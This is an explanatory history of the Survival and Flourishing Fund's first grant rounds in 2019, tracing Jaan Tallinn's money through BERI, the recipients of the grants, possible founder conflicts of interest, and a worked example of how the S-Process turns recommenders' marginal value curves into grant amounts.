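# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's First Grant Round, 2019-Q3

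## How Jaan Tallinn's money came to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2017–2019

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects and evaluates grant applications for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. In the third quarter of 2019, SFF made its first six grants, totaling $880,000, to organizations concerned with existential risk, rationality and effective altruism. An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people cannot control. Rationality here means the study and teaching of better reasoning. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

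Today the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund", which runs the applications and evaluation while donors decide where to give. In 2019 it was closer to an ordinary fund. Its first round drew on the roughly $2 million it had started with, which had come from Tallinn through a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

### BERI and its grants program

Tallinn was an established donor in this field before BERI existed. According to the Longterm Wiki, he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and, in 2014, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies.

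Andrew Critch was involved in nearly every step of this history. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at UC Berkeley and worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital. He also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from endangering people. SFF lists him as a co-founder of BERI. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, names only him as founder and gives the year as 2017.

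BERI was founded to give researchers help that universities supply slowly or not at all, rather than to make grants. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), Critch asked for $50,000 to offer administrative help, technical support and consultations with experts through a nonprofit that could serve several groups and move faster because it was outside any one university. The fund gave all the money it had, $14,838.02, and its manager found the rest elsewhere. In a proposal to the foundation Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) explained that it would at first support only people working on AI safety, because its leaders had experience in that area. Open Philanthropy granted it $403,890 in July.

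The grants program followed in September 2017. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Issa Rice compiled mostly from BERI's own blog and reports, covers the program's first months. The table below lists the larger grants from that timeline and a grant that MIRI announced in April 2019.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | |
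| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | |
| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $50,000 | |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | CFAR | $100,000 | |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of LessWrong 2.0 |
| April 2019 | MIRI | $600,000 | |

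General support is money that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, rather than on one project. CFAR's $800,000 counted as general support, although both sides had a building in mind. BERI paid CFAR a $100,000 project grant for LessWrong 2.0, a new version of an online forum about rationality.

Tallinn made his large gift after the program had started. According to Timelines Wiki, which cites BERI's activity update for December 2017, he gave about $5 million that month specifically to the grants program. The EA Forum's entry gives a total of more than $7 million from Tallinn to BERI by July 2022. That total is compatible with the $5 million figure but is a weak check on it, because it covers general support for BERI and its collaborations with other organizations and may leave out money that Tallinn gave for BERI to pass on.

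The grants in the table from December 2017 onward total $1.7 million. The roughly $2 million that later went to SFF brings the sum to about $3.7 million, so a single gift of $5 million could have paid for all of it. However, Tallinn may have given again in 2018 or 2019, so some of the money may have come from later gifts. The $5 million gift cannot have paid for the September and October grants, which came before it.

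The main recipients of BERI's early grants were organizations that Tallinn, the donor, or Critch, BERI's founder, had helped to build or had worked for. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Critch had co-founded CFAR and worked at MIRI. Some overlap was hard to avoid because the field had few organizations in 2017.

Outsiders could also easily miss Tallinn's part. MIRI thanked BERI for the $600,000 and named BERI among its largest funders of the past few years, but did not mention Tallinn. In the same post, MIRI announced $2,112,500 over two years from Open Philanthropy, which had set the amount by averaging the votes of a small committee. MIRI gave no comparable account of how BERI had chosen its amount.

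### A second pot of money

In January 2018 BERI's leaders incorporated another charity, the BERI Support Fund, to make grants that would further BERI's mission. Critch was its president. Its 2018 tax return, available on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings, lists one contribution of property worth $1,532,801. The donor's name is withheld in the public version. The fund sold the property at a loss of $19,423 and ended the year with about $1.5 million. It reported that it had begun some grant investigations but finished none.

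The Support Fund spent about $1.1 million in 2019, according to Siviq's summary of its later filings. BERI made its grant to SFF the same year, but there is little evidence that the two are connected. SFF attributes its founding money to BERI's Organizational Grants Program and does not mention the Support Fund, whose 2019 spending could as easily have gone to other charities. Tallinn is an obvious candidate for the unnamed donor, but the filing does not establish that it was him.

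### The hand-off of August 2019

By late August 2019 BERI had posted a short notice on its website about the future of Tallinn's grants. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, copied the notice to the EA Forum on 27 August. BERI, which had helped grant Tallinn's donations to charities, was "planning to hand off our involvement in grant-making" to one or more teams or processes separate from itself. The notice did not name SFF. BERI added that it understood Tallinn would keep sponsoring grants to reduce existential risk through other entities.

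BERI was giving up the work of choosing and making grants to organizations with Tallinn's money. It kept making grants to individuals as part of its collaborations with research groups. In the fall of 2018, it had also used Tallinn's money to run an open competition for individual grants, and it had not decided whether to ask him to fund another.

Critch was to oversee the transfer. BERI said he had been instrumental in making the grants and would probably continue as an independent adviser to Tallinn. According to SFF, Critch established the fund with Tallinn's support and co-developed the S-Process, the allocation method that SFF later became known for.

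In the text that Griffes copied, BERI gave no reason for the change, but its later filings suggest a return to its original business. In its tax return for 2021, available on Siviq, BERI named free services to university research groups as its main strategy. Critch's unpaid work also fell, from an average of 7.7 hours a week in 2018 for organizations related to the Support Fund (in practice, BERI) to one hour a week by 2021 as BERI's president and chair. Sawyer Bernath had run the organization since 2020.

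BERI continued to make some organizational grants. In 2021 it paid $531,227 to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a California charity, for regranting, with the purpose listed as "Survival and Flourishing". That year it was also still administering three older project grants.

SFF's takeover of part of BERI's grant-making became public within two weeks of Griffes's post. On 9 September he commented that SFF now seemed to be running some of Tallinn's grants to organizations, and pointed to a new EA Forum post, *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*. The post was by someone who was helping to distribute the money in SFF's next round and who understood SFF to be "taking over a significant chunk" of BERI's grant-making.

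### From BERI's account to the first grants

SFF says its founding money was a grant of about $2 million, received in 2019 from BERI's Organizational Grants Program, which Tallinn's donations had funded. The money was then held in a donor-advised fund (DAF), listed in SFF's tables as "SFF DAF", which supplied the first round's grants.

A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. Once a donor contributes money or other assets, the sponsor owns them, so the donor cannot take them back. The donor or the donor's adviser recommends grants to other charities, and the sponsor makes the payments. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's *A Guide to Donor Advised Funds* presents this as a simple way to give, in which the donor takes the tax deduction at the start and the grants can follow at once or over time. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of the foundation,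 objects that money in a DAF can sit for years without reaching a working charity, whereas private foundations must pay out a minimum.

The deduction can hardly have mattered in SFF's case, since the payment into the account came from BERI, which was already tax-exempt. The DAF was useful because it let SFF recommend grants without first becoming a grant-making charity with its own board and annual filings.

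The money therefore moved from donor to recipient in three payments. Tallinn gave to BERI, and BERI's Organizational Grants Program granted about $2 million to the DAF. The DAF's sponsor held that money and, after SFF's advisers had made their recommendations, paid the receiving charity. The receiving charity is the legal entity that takes the money, and sometimes it only hosts the project that will spend it.

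The evidence suggests that BERI supplied the money for the first round and SFF made the recommendations. SFF describes BERI as a funder, and BERI had announced that the work would go to teams separate from itself. Once the money was in a DAF, BERI no longer owned it and could not have made the grants from its own accounts.

On 27 August, with five weeks of the third quarter left, BERI's notice still described the hand-off as a plan. Some of the thinking behind the first grants may well have begun while Critch was handling Tallinn's grants at BERI. He was on both sides of the transfer, and the people assessing applicants that summer could have stayed the same even when the money's legal owner changed.

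It is less certain where the account was in 2019. SFF writes, in the present tense, that it maintains a DAF at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and occasionally uses other DAFs. Impala's profile of BERI as a grant-maker, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, lists $2.5 million from BERI to the foundation, the largest sum for any recipient shown. A charity that supports existential risk researchers has few obvious reasons to send a community foundation that much except to fund a DAF, and the amount is of the right order of magnitude.

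But Impala gives no year for the payment and lists the foundation among BERI's recent grantees. The total is also about half a million dollars more than the founding grant, so it may combine several transfers or have nothing to do with 2019. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* in turn lists $1,514,060 from the foundation to BERI in 2024. The foundation holds accounts for many donors, so its name on a payment does not identify the account behind it. On this evidence, the Silicon Valley foundation most likely held SFF's DAF in 2019, but this is not confirmed.

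Because of how it was set up, SFF could make grants only to charities, as the September post explained. Anyone with a project therefore had to belong to an existing charity, start a new one, or persuade one to sponsor the project. BERI's payment to CFAR for LessWrong 2.0 had followed the same pattern a year and a half earlier.

The first six grants used $880,000, or about 44 percent, of the founding money. That left roughly $1.1 million, and SFF was already inviting applications for a second round of $1 million to $2 million.

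## The six grants of 2019-Q3

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists its first six grants at the end of the recommendations on its website. It gives "SFF DAF" as the source of all six and general support as their purpose.

| Organization | Amount | Share of round | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | $280,000 | 31.8% | Centre for Effective Altruism, USA |
| LessWrong 2.0 | $260,000 | 29.5% | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) |
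| Future of Life Institute | $130,000 | 14.8% | Future of Life Institute |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $110,000 | 12.5% | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | $60,000 | 6.8% | Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | $40,000 | 4.5% | University of Cambridge |

The amounts add up to $880,000. The two largest grants, to 80,000 Hours and LessWrong 2.0, came to $540,000, or 61 percent.

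Four of the six organizations took their grants through another legal entity. CFAR hosted LessWrong, so it received $370,000, 42 percent of the round and more than any other charity. Only $110,000 of this was for CFAR's own work. In an overview of its finances, CFAR leaves LessWrong out of all its figures and explains that LessWrong was legally part of CFAR but had separate funding and management.

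The round looks in part like a continuation of BERI's grants program. BERI had already given money to the Future of Life Institute, CFAR and LessWrong, and these three received $500,000 of the round's $880,000. MIRI, another regular BERI recipient, received no grant, perhaps because BERI had given it $600,000 as recently as April.

### The recipients and their budgets

80,000 Hours gives career advice. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, wrote in *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* (2019) that the organization offered online research and in-person advice to talented graduates aged 20 to 40. The aim was to fill skill shortages in work on what 80,000 Hours considers the world's most pressing problems. Gertler (2020) reported in *EA Organization Updates* that in December 2019 the organization added over 170 positions to its job board and released its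 most popular podcast episode up to then, an interview with the philosopher David Chalmers.

SFF's largest grant of the round, $280,000 to 80,000 Hours, was a modest addition to that organization's income. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $4,795,803 to 80,000 Hours over two years, or about $2.4 million a year. SFF's grant was about 12 percent of that yearly figure.

80,000 Hours does not credit SFF by name. *Our donors*, its list of those who have given more than £25,000, includes Tallinn and the Support Fund, BERI's sister charity, for 2019. The Support Fund gave only in that year, and its total was between £100,000 and £400,000. SFF's $280,000 was worth roughly £220,000 at the time, which is within that range, so 80,000 Hours may have recorded SFF's grant under the Support Fund's name. If so, the Support Fund had a closer connection to SFF than its tax filings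 suggest. But the Support Fund had enough money to make a separate grant of this size. If it did, SFF's grant might be anonymous, under Tallinn's name, or missing from the list.

SFF gave $260,000 to LessWrong 2.0, the rationality forum, more than two and a half times what BERI had paid toward its development. In 2019, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace were working on the site and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The grant can't be compared with LessWrong's budget for that year, because no budget is public and CFAR's accounts exclude LessWrong.

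CFAR (2019) reported that it had spent about a third of its staff time since 2018 on AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops run with MIRI that recruited and trained programmers for technical work on AI safety. Twelve graduates had gone on to jobs or internships in the field, and CFAR believed that the workshops had played a real part in nine of those cases. It admitted that such estimates were hard to make, because neither staff nor participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without the workshops. It also admitted that it had explained its goals badly, even to its funders, and that its staff regularly burned out.

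In the first eleven months of 2019, CFAR took in about $1.5 million, 84 percent of it from grants. SFF's $110,000 was about 7 percent of that income, assuming the money had arrived by then. It probably had, because the $575,000 in grants that CFAR still expected on 1 December equals Open Philanthropy's $375,000 grant for 2020 plus the $200,000 that SFF and Tallinn recommended for CFAR in the following round.

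At the spending rate CFAR planned for 2020, $110,000 would last slightly less than a month. Other funders gave considerably more:

- Open Philanthropy had been giving CFAR about $500,000 a year since 2016.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on existential risk and related causes, made an unrestricted donation of $150,000, listed in Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019).
- The same fund recommended another $150,000 in August, and an anonymous donor paid it.

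SFF mattered to CFAR more as a possible source of future money. Open Philanthropy had decided to stop its general support, and the $375,000 was a partial exit grant. CFAR had about twelve months of funding left, short of the eighteen it aimed for, and it planned to ask SFF for a "renewal" of $225,000 a year, about twice what SFF had given it in the third quarter. BERI had also been a much larger supporter the year before, supplying half of CFAR's $2.2 million in revenue.

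SFF granted the Future of Life Institute $130,000, somewhat more than Open Philanthropy, which lists a $100,000 general support grant for 2019. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates the Open Philanthropy grant to October. The institute's work that year included the Beneficial AGI 2019 conference, a meeting on the future of advanced AI at which GCRI staff spoke.

The comparison is unusual because SFF was a far smaller funder than Open Philanthropy. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made a single grant of $20.2 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, more than twenty times the total of SFF's entire first round.

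The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small think tank that studies several kinds of catastrophe together, including nuclear war, asteroids and AI. It is the only one of the six recipients for which SFF's grant can be shown to have made a large difference. In GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019), executive director Seth Baum put the annual budget at about $250,000, so SFF's $60,000 would cover nearly three months. GCRI thanked SFF and the donor Gordon Irlam by name, and had enough in reserve to operate into early 2021.

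GCRI had published five pieces by the time of the report. One was a paper on whether nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids would reduce the total risk to humanity, given that they might also make nuclear war more likely. GCRI also ran an advising program that reached more than 50 people, from undergraduates to senior scholars, and whose main expense was a $150 phone subscription. Most of its funding in 2019 was for work on AI. Baum especially wanted money for comparing one risk with another, but had found that funders usually paid for work on a specific risk. SFF's general support was not restricted in this way, so GCRI could spend it on such comparisons, but whether it did is unknown.

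The smallest grant, $40,000, went to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research center at the University of Cambridge. In a report from early 2020, the Centre described filling three positions for a new project, *A Science of Global Risk*, with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. It had also planned an international conference on catastrophic risk for April 2020 but postponed it. SFF's grant would have covered little of the salaries for three new staff, so its contribution was probably minor here too.

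### Founders' ties to the recipients

The two recipients that Tallinn had co-founded, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, together received $170,000, or 19 percent of the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Critch as a co-founder of CFAR, and adding the grant for CFAR's own work brings the total to $280,000, or 32 percent. This total excludes LessWrong's grant because CFAR was only LessWrong's legal host. Including it would raise the share to a misleading 61 percent.

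Critch's ties are a more delicate matter than Tallinn's. Tallinn was the original donor, and it is ordinary for a donor to support organizations he helped to start. He could have given to both without going through BERI or SFF. Critch, as overseer of the hand-off, may have been advising on a gift of someone else's money to CFAR, which he had helped to start. There is no direct evidence of whether he assessed CFAR for this round.

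The amounts do not show an obvious preference for the founders' own organizations. The largest grant went to 80,000 Hours, which neither man is known to have founded, and the smallest went to a center that Tallinn had founded. But the amounts cannot rule out favoritism. A fair test would compare the six recipients with the organizations that SFF considered and turned down, and SFF has not published a list of those. Personal knowledge can also improve a decision, because someone who has worked inside an organization may know its weaknesses better than an outsider who reads its application.

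Another possible tie involves Habryka, who worked on LessWrong and was one of the named recommenders in the fourth quarter. No known document shows that he took part in the third-quarter decisions, and his later role is not evidence that he did.

The Long-Term Future Fund was much more open about such ties in the same quarter. Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists 13 grants worth $415,697, with the managers' reasons for making them. One manager, Alex Zhu, disclosed that a recipient had been living with him for about six weeks, and included comments from fellow manager Habryka to compensate. Such disclosure lets readers discount a judgment they think is biased, though it does not remove the conflict of interest. SFF gave more than twice as much money to fewer than half as many recipients, and there is no known explanation for any of its choices.

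### How SFF chose the six

No announcement, call for applications or list of recommenders is known for the third quarter. The only known confirmation from 2019 of a specific grant amount came from a recipient, GCRI. Its director of communications, de Neufville (2019), reported the $60,000 grant in *September 2019 Newsletter* and described SFF as "a new donor-advised fund held at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation". This confirms where the account was held in 2019, which SFF's later description of itself does not make clear.

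The newsletter also shows that SFF had settled at least one grant by the end of September, about a month after BERI's notice. The application call in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* was for the fourth quarter and did not close until 4 October, so the first six grants almost certainly did not come from it. SFF may have invited the six grantees to apply, or relied on what Critch and others had learned about them through BERI.

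Any public explanation of the round would most likely have been on SFF's original website, which the September post linked to. SFF later moved to a different address. Its *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) directed people who wanted individual grants to a related fund called SAF, which by then was using the original address. No archived copy of the 2019 site is known.

It is also unclear whether SFF used the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process") in its first round. The S-Process turns numerical judgments from funders and recommenders into grant amounts. SFF introduces its list as grants it has recommended "using the S-Process and the Initiative Committee". The Initiative Committee came later, so taken literally, this means the first six grants went through the S-Process. But the list runs from 2019 to 2026, and SFF may have written the introduction with the hundreds of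 later grants in mind.

The first published account of the method came one quarter later, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). The announcement applied the name "S-Process" to the process behind the fourth-quarter grants and did not mention an earlier round. SFF said it would continue to show all its grants on its homepage, but would list a grant as an S-Process grant only if an S-Process round had endorsed it.

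That promise is some evidence that the first round used the method. If SFF has kept the promise, the six grants needed an S-Process endorsement to appear under their present heading. The evidence is weak, though, because SFF was explaining how it would treat grants outside the fourth-quarter process, and it may not have applied the rule to grants it had already made.

The homepage list does not include every 2019 grant. It omits all 15 grants that SFF's fourth-quarter announcement said Tallinn would make with his own money. He may have made similar grants in the third quarter, so his giving that quarter may have been higher than the $880,000 that SFF lists from its own account.

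SFF might have tried an early version of the S-Process in the third quarter, since it had a working spreadsheet by the fourth. But it was still developing that spreadsheet at the end of the year, and a small group could have agreed on six grants to well-known organizations without it.

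## The 2019-Q4 round and the first published account of the S-Process

SFF's second round began with the September call for applications, *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (Habryka, 2019). The organizers planned to distribute $1 million to $2 million. SFF had less than $2 million left after its first round, so they probably assumed that Tallinn would add his own money.

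A commenter asked whether the charities-only rule excluded academics, whose universities are charities under US law. Habryka guessed that academics could apply but was only 80 percent confident. Another commenter asked Critch, who thought it seemed fine. Two research groups, at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, later received grants.

In *Survival and Flourishing Fund applications closing in 3 days*, a reminder on LessWrong, the organizers said they had not received many applications. SFF never published the final number, so the success rate is unknown.

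### The recommenders and the funders

At the end of the process, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced that six people had served as recommenders, who evaluate applications and say how valuable it would be to fund each one. Five of the six let SFF publish their names: Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka.

Rogstad is a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Microsoft and co-founded Arbital, a knowledge-sharing platform built partly to help people reason about existential risk. Habryka and Zhu also helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, and Zhu left early the next year (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020).

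The process allocated money from two funders in this round. One was Tallinn, giving in his own name, and the other was SFF, spending what remained of its founding grant. Someone had to enter SFF's preferences as a funder, including how much to trust each recommender, but SFF did not say who. This matters because Critch, SFF's founder, was also one of the recommenders SFF had to evaluate.

### The method as SFF described it in 2019

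According to the announcement, recommenders and funders worked in a shared spreadsheet of "marginal utility functions", which SFF later called marginal value functions. Each function is a curve showing the value of the next dollar to a recipient, given how much it already has. The curve normally slopes down. For example, a small institute's first $50,000 might keep it open, while its fifth $50,000 might pay for a conference it could do without.

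Recommenders drew curves estimating the value of giving to each organization. Funders drew similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much they wanted each recommender to direct the funder's next dollar. These curves determined each recommender's weight with each funder, so Tallinn and SFF could weight the same person differently.

Once all the curves were in place, participants could simulate many "counterfactual delegation scenarios". For example, a funder could see which grants would result from trusting one recommender more and another less. The name "Simulation Process" comes from these simulations.

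The funders then made final adjustments to the amounts. They could also make grants that the process had not endorsed, and everyone could talk outside the process as much as they liked. The spreadsheet's results were therefore advisory.

SFF's short biography of Critch calls him a co-developer of the S-Process but does not name his collaborators. Habryka has since described himself to Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for software projects, as having "historically built the S-process" and worked closely with SFF on it. The two accounts are compatible, but neither shows who designed which part or how much of the method existed in the fall of 2019.

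### From curves to grant amounts

In 2019 SFF did not explain how the spreadsheet turned these curves into grant amounts, but its later announcements explain part of the method. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), recommenders gave every application its own curve and revised the curves as they discussed them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described an algorithm that distributes money on behalf of each recommender in turn, using that person's curves to set priorities.

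In fuller descriptions from later rounds, the money is allocated in small increments. Each increment goes to the recommender the funder values most at the margin, and that recommender passes it to the organization they value most. Both values then fall, and the process repeats.

In an invented example, a funder has $40,000 to give in four steps of $10,000, with two recommenders, A and B, and three organizations, X, Y and Z.

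- The funder values A at 10 and B at 8.5. Each value falls by 1 for every step that the recommender receives.
- A values X at 10 and Y at 7. B values Z at 9 and X at 8. All other values are 0.
- Each positive value falls by 2 for every $10,000 that the organization holds, whoever supplied it.

| Step | Funder's values | Recommender chosen | That recommender's values | Recipient of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
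| 1 | A 10, B 8.5 | A | X 10, Y 7, Z 0 | X |
| 2 | A 9, B 8.5 | A | X 8, Y 7, Z 0 | X |
| 3 | A 8, B 8.5 | B | X 4, Y 0, Z 9 | Z |
| 4 | A 8, B 7.5 | A | X 6, Y 7, Z 0 | Y |

X ends up with $20,000, and Y and Z with $10,000 each. At step 3 the funder lets B direct the money, because A has already directed $20,000 and the funder now values A's next choice less. At step 4 A directs the money again and prefers Y, because X already has $20,000.

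The same curves give different grants if the funder changes how the decision is made:

| How the funder decides | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step to the recommender valued most | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Average A's and B's values | $30,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Send everything through A | $30,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Send everything through B | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

Y gets nothing under averaging. Its average value starts at 3.5 because B thinks it is worthless, while X's starts at 9 and is still 5 after two grants. Under the step-by-step rule, A's support alone is enough to fund Y.

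SFF intended this effect. It wrote in the 2019 announcement that the system generally favored projects that at least one recommender was excited to fund over projects that everyone was excited to fund, so the grants did not reflect the group's average opinion. The argument for such a rule is that an unusual project may look good only to the one person who understands it, and averaging would let the others outweigh that person. The drawback is that a project can be funded because of one recommender's mistake, even when the others have good reasons for doubt.

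Under this rule, unlike with averaging, recommenders also gain nothing by inflating all their numbers. If B multiplied every value by 100, the four grants would stay the same, because B's numbers are used only to rank B's own options and the funder decides separately when B gets a turn. In an average, B's inflated numbers would outweigh A's.

Recommenders can still try to game the process by hiding their interest in an organization that they expect someone else to fund. In the example, if A hid its interest in X by giving it a value of 0, A's three steps would all go to Y and B's only step would still go to Z, so X would get nothing. But with a fifth step, B would fund X without A spending any of its share.

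Habryka told Chen that the solution to this problem is for the funder to move last. The funder can then read the recommenders' reasoning, check whether anyone is gaming the system, and give less or withdraw altogether. Moving last also lets the funder see what an extra sum would fund before committing it. In the example, with honest values, a fifth $10,000 would go to Z through B.

The 2019 spreadsheet may not have used exactly the step-by-step rule. Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 program that Habryka launched with Tallinn as its main funder, used a version in which evaluators first spent their budgets as though nobody else were giving. Where their choices overlapped, they got back part of the money to spend again. If four evaluators each gave the same organization the same $1,000, each recovered $750. Habryka's team settled on this version after trying many others. With $30,000 for A and $10,000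 for B, the Lightspeed version would produce the same grants as the first line of the table above, because A's and B's choices would not overlap. With other budgets, the two rules can produce different grants.

### The veto

Any recommender could unilaterally veto the group's official endorsement of a grant. A funder could still support the project, but SFF would leave the grant off the published S-Process list.

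In the example, B could veto the endorsement of Y. The funder could still pay Y its $10,000, but readers would see only the $30,000 for X and Z. An organization thus needed only one strong supporter to get money, but it could appear on the list only if no recommender vetoed its endorsement.

The veto kept publicly named recommenders from seeming to endorse grants they opposed. But it also meant that the announcement could leave out the most disputed grants, which outsiders might most want to examine. SFF still had the veto in late 2020. By the second half of 2023 it showed dissent more openly, with an asterisk next to any grant that a recommender wished to disown publicly.

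There is no sign that SFF itself made a vetoed grant in the fourth quarter of 2019. The cumulative list on its homepage has the same 14 SFF grants for the quarter as the announcement. The list omits Tallinn's grants from this round, so it can't show whether he made a vetoed grant.

### The grants

SFF made 14 grants totaling $920,000, and Tallinn made 15 totaling $1,090,000. Together they gave $2.01 million to 20 recipients, all for general support.

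| Recipient | From SFF | From Tallinn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity Research Institute | $160,000 | $140,000 | $300,000 |
| Ought | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Median Group | $50,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| Topos Institute | | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | $10,000 | $130,000 | $140,000 |
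| 80,000 Hours | $40,000 | $70,000 | $110,000 |
| AI Impacts | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Optimizing Awakening and Kindness (OAK) | $100,000 | | $100,000 |
| APPG for Future Generations | | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Charter Cities Institute | $60,000 | | $60,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | $50,000 | | $50,000 |
| The Future Society | | $50,000 | $50,000 |
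| Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub | | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics and Society | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Earth Law Center | $30,000 | | $30,000 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | $30,000 | | $30,000 |
| Laboratory for Social Minds | | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Jason Crawford | | $20,000 | $20,000 |

These were the amounts SFF intended to grant. SFF warned that some grants might fall through if the paperwork proved too difficult, and that it might add others later. CFAR seems to have been counting on its $200,000 by 1 December, eight weeks after the deadline.

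Four recipients from the third quarter received grants again. CFAR and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk each got nearly twice as much as before, while 80,000 Hours and GCRI got half as much or less. LessWrong and the Future of Life Institute received nothing this time. They may not have applied, since both had received six-figure grants a few months earlier.

The new recipients extended SFF's funding well beyond the organizations that BERI had supported. The largest total went to an institute for longevity research, and other money went to environmental law and charter cities (new cities with their own rules). The rule that favors a single enthusiast may explain some of this variety. The open call could explain it just as well, because it allowed applications from organizations that Critch and Tallinn might not have thought of.

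Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, was funded as an individual even though SFF could not pay individuals. Tallinn's $20,000 went to the Mercatus Center, a research center, on Crawford's behalf. In November, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) had also given $25,000 to Crawford and $50,000 to the Topos Institute. Zhu was both a manager of that fund and a recommender for SFF, so the two funders' choices were not fully independent.

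Nine organizations received money from both SFF and Tallinn, often in very different amounts. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, got $10,000 from SFF and $130,000 from Tallinn. Tallinn may have given more weight than SFF did to a recommender who favored ALLFED, or one of the funders may have changed the amount at the end. SFF did not publish the curves or the weights, so outsiders cannot recalculate any of the grants.

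### Totals for 2019

SFF's own grants in the two quarters came to $1.8 million, about 90 percent of its founding grant of roughly $2 million. That should have left about $200,000, but SFF lists another $650,000 from the same account in the first half of 2020, so new money had almost certainly come in by then.

The known total for both rounds, including Tallinn's direct grants, is $2.89 million. SFF's cumulative list omits more than a third of this total and more than half of the fourth-quarter money.

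### CFAR and conflicts of interest

CFAR received the third-largest total of the fourth quarter, and Critch, one of its co-founders, was a recommender. The announcement describes no rule keeping recommenders from evaluating organizations to which they have close ties, though they may have had an informal one. Habryka's project, LessWrong, received nothing. Recusal might explain that, but LessWrong's large grant in the previous quarter would explain it equally well.

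A conflict of interest is more serious in the S-Process than under a majority vote, because one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to secure a grant. The main protection was the funders' power to give a recommender less weight or to change the final amounts. For Tallinn's $50,000 to CFAR, this power was a real check because someone other than Critch held it. It is less clear whether SFF's $150,000 had the same check, since nobody outside knows who exercised SFF's powers as a funder. The other recommenders could have vetoed the endorsement of CFAR, but none did.

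Organizations that Tallinn or Critch had co-founded received 13 percent of the money in the fourth quarter, down from 32 percent in the third. The fourth-quarter recipients among them were CFAR and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which together got $270,000. SFF allowed recommenders to publish their own inputs if they protected applicants' privacy and the identity of any anonymous colleague. Critch's inputs, if published, would show whether he had scored CFAR.

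## What became of the process and the first grantees, 2020–2026

SFF ran two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 and one main round a year from 2024. On its home page in early 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed these yearly totals:

| Year | Gifts and grants |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2 million |
| 2020 | $5 million |
| 2021 | $20 million |
| 2022 | $16 million |
| 2023 | $33 million |
| 2024 | $41 million |
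| 2025 | $35 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list supports these figures where they are easy to check. Its entries add up to $5.4 million for 2020 and $40.6 million for 2024. The 2019 figure seems to leave out the $1.09 million that Tallinn gave directly in the fourth quarter. With that money included, giving grew about fourteenfold between 2019 and 2024, rather than twentyfold.

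The grant rounds grew from about $24 million in 2024 to nearly $35 million in 2025, so the apparent drop in 2025 is also misleading. About $16.6 million of the 2024 total came through the Initiative Committee, SFF's channel for grants outside the S-Process, including $4 million for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

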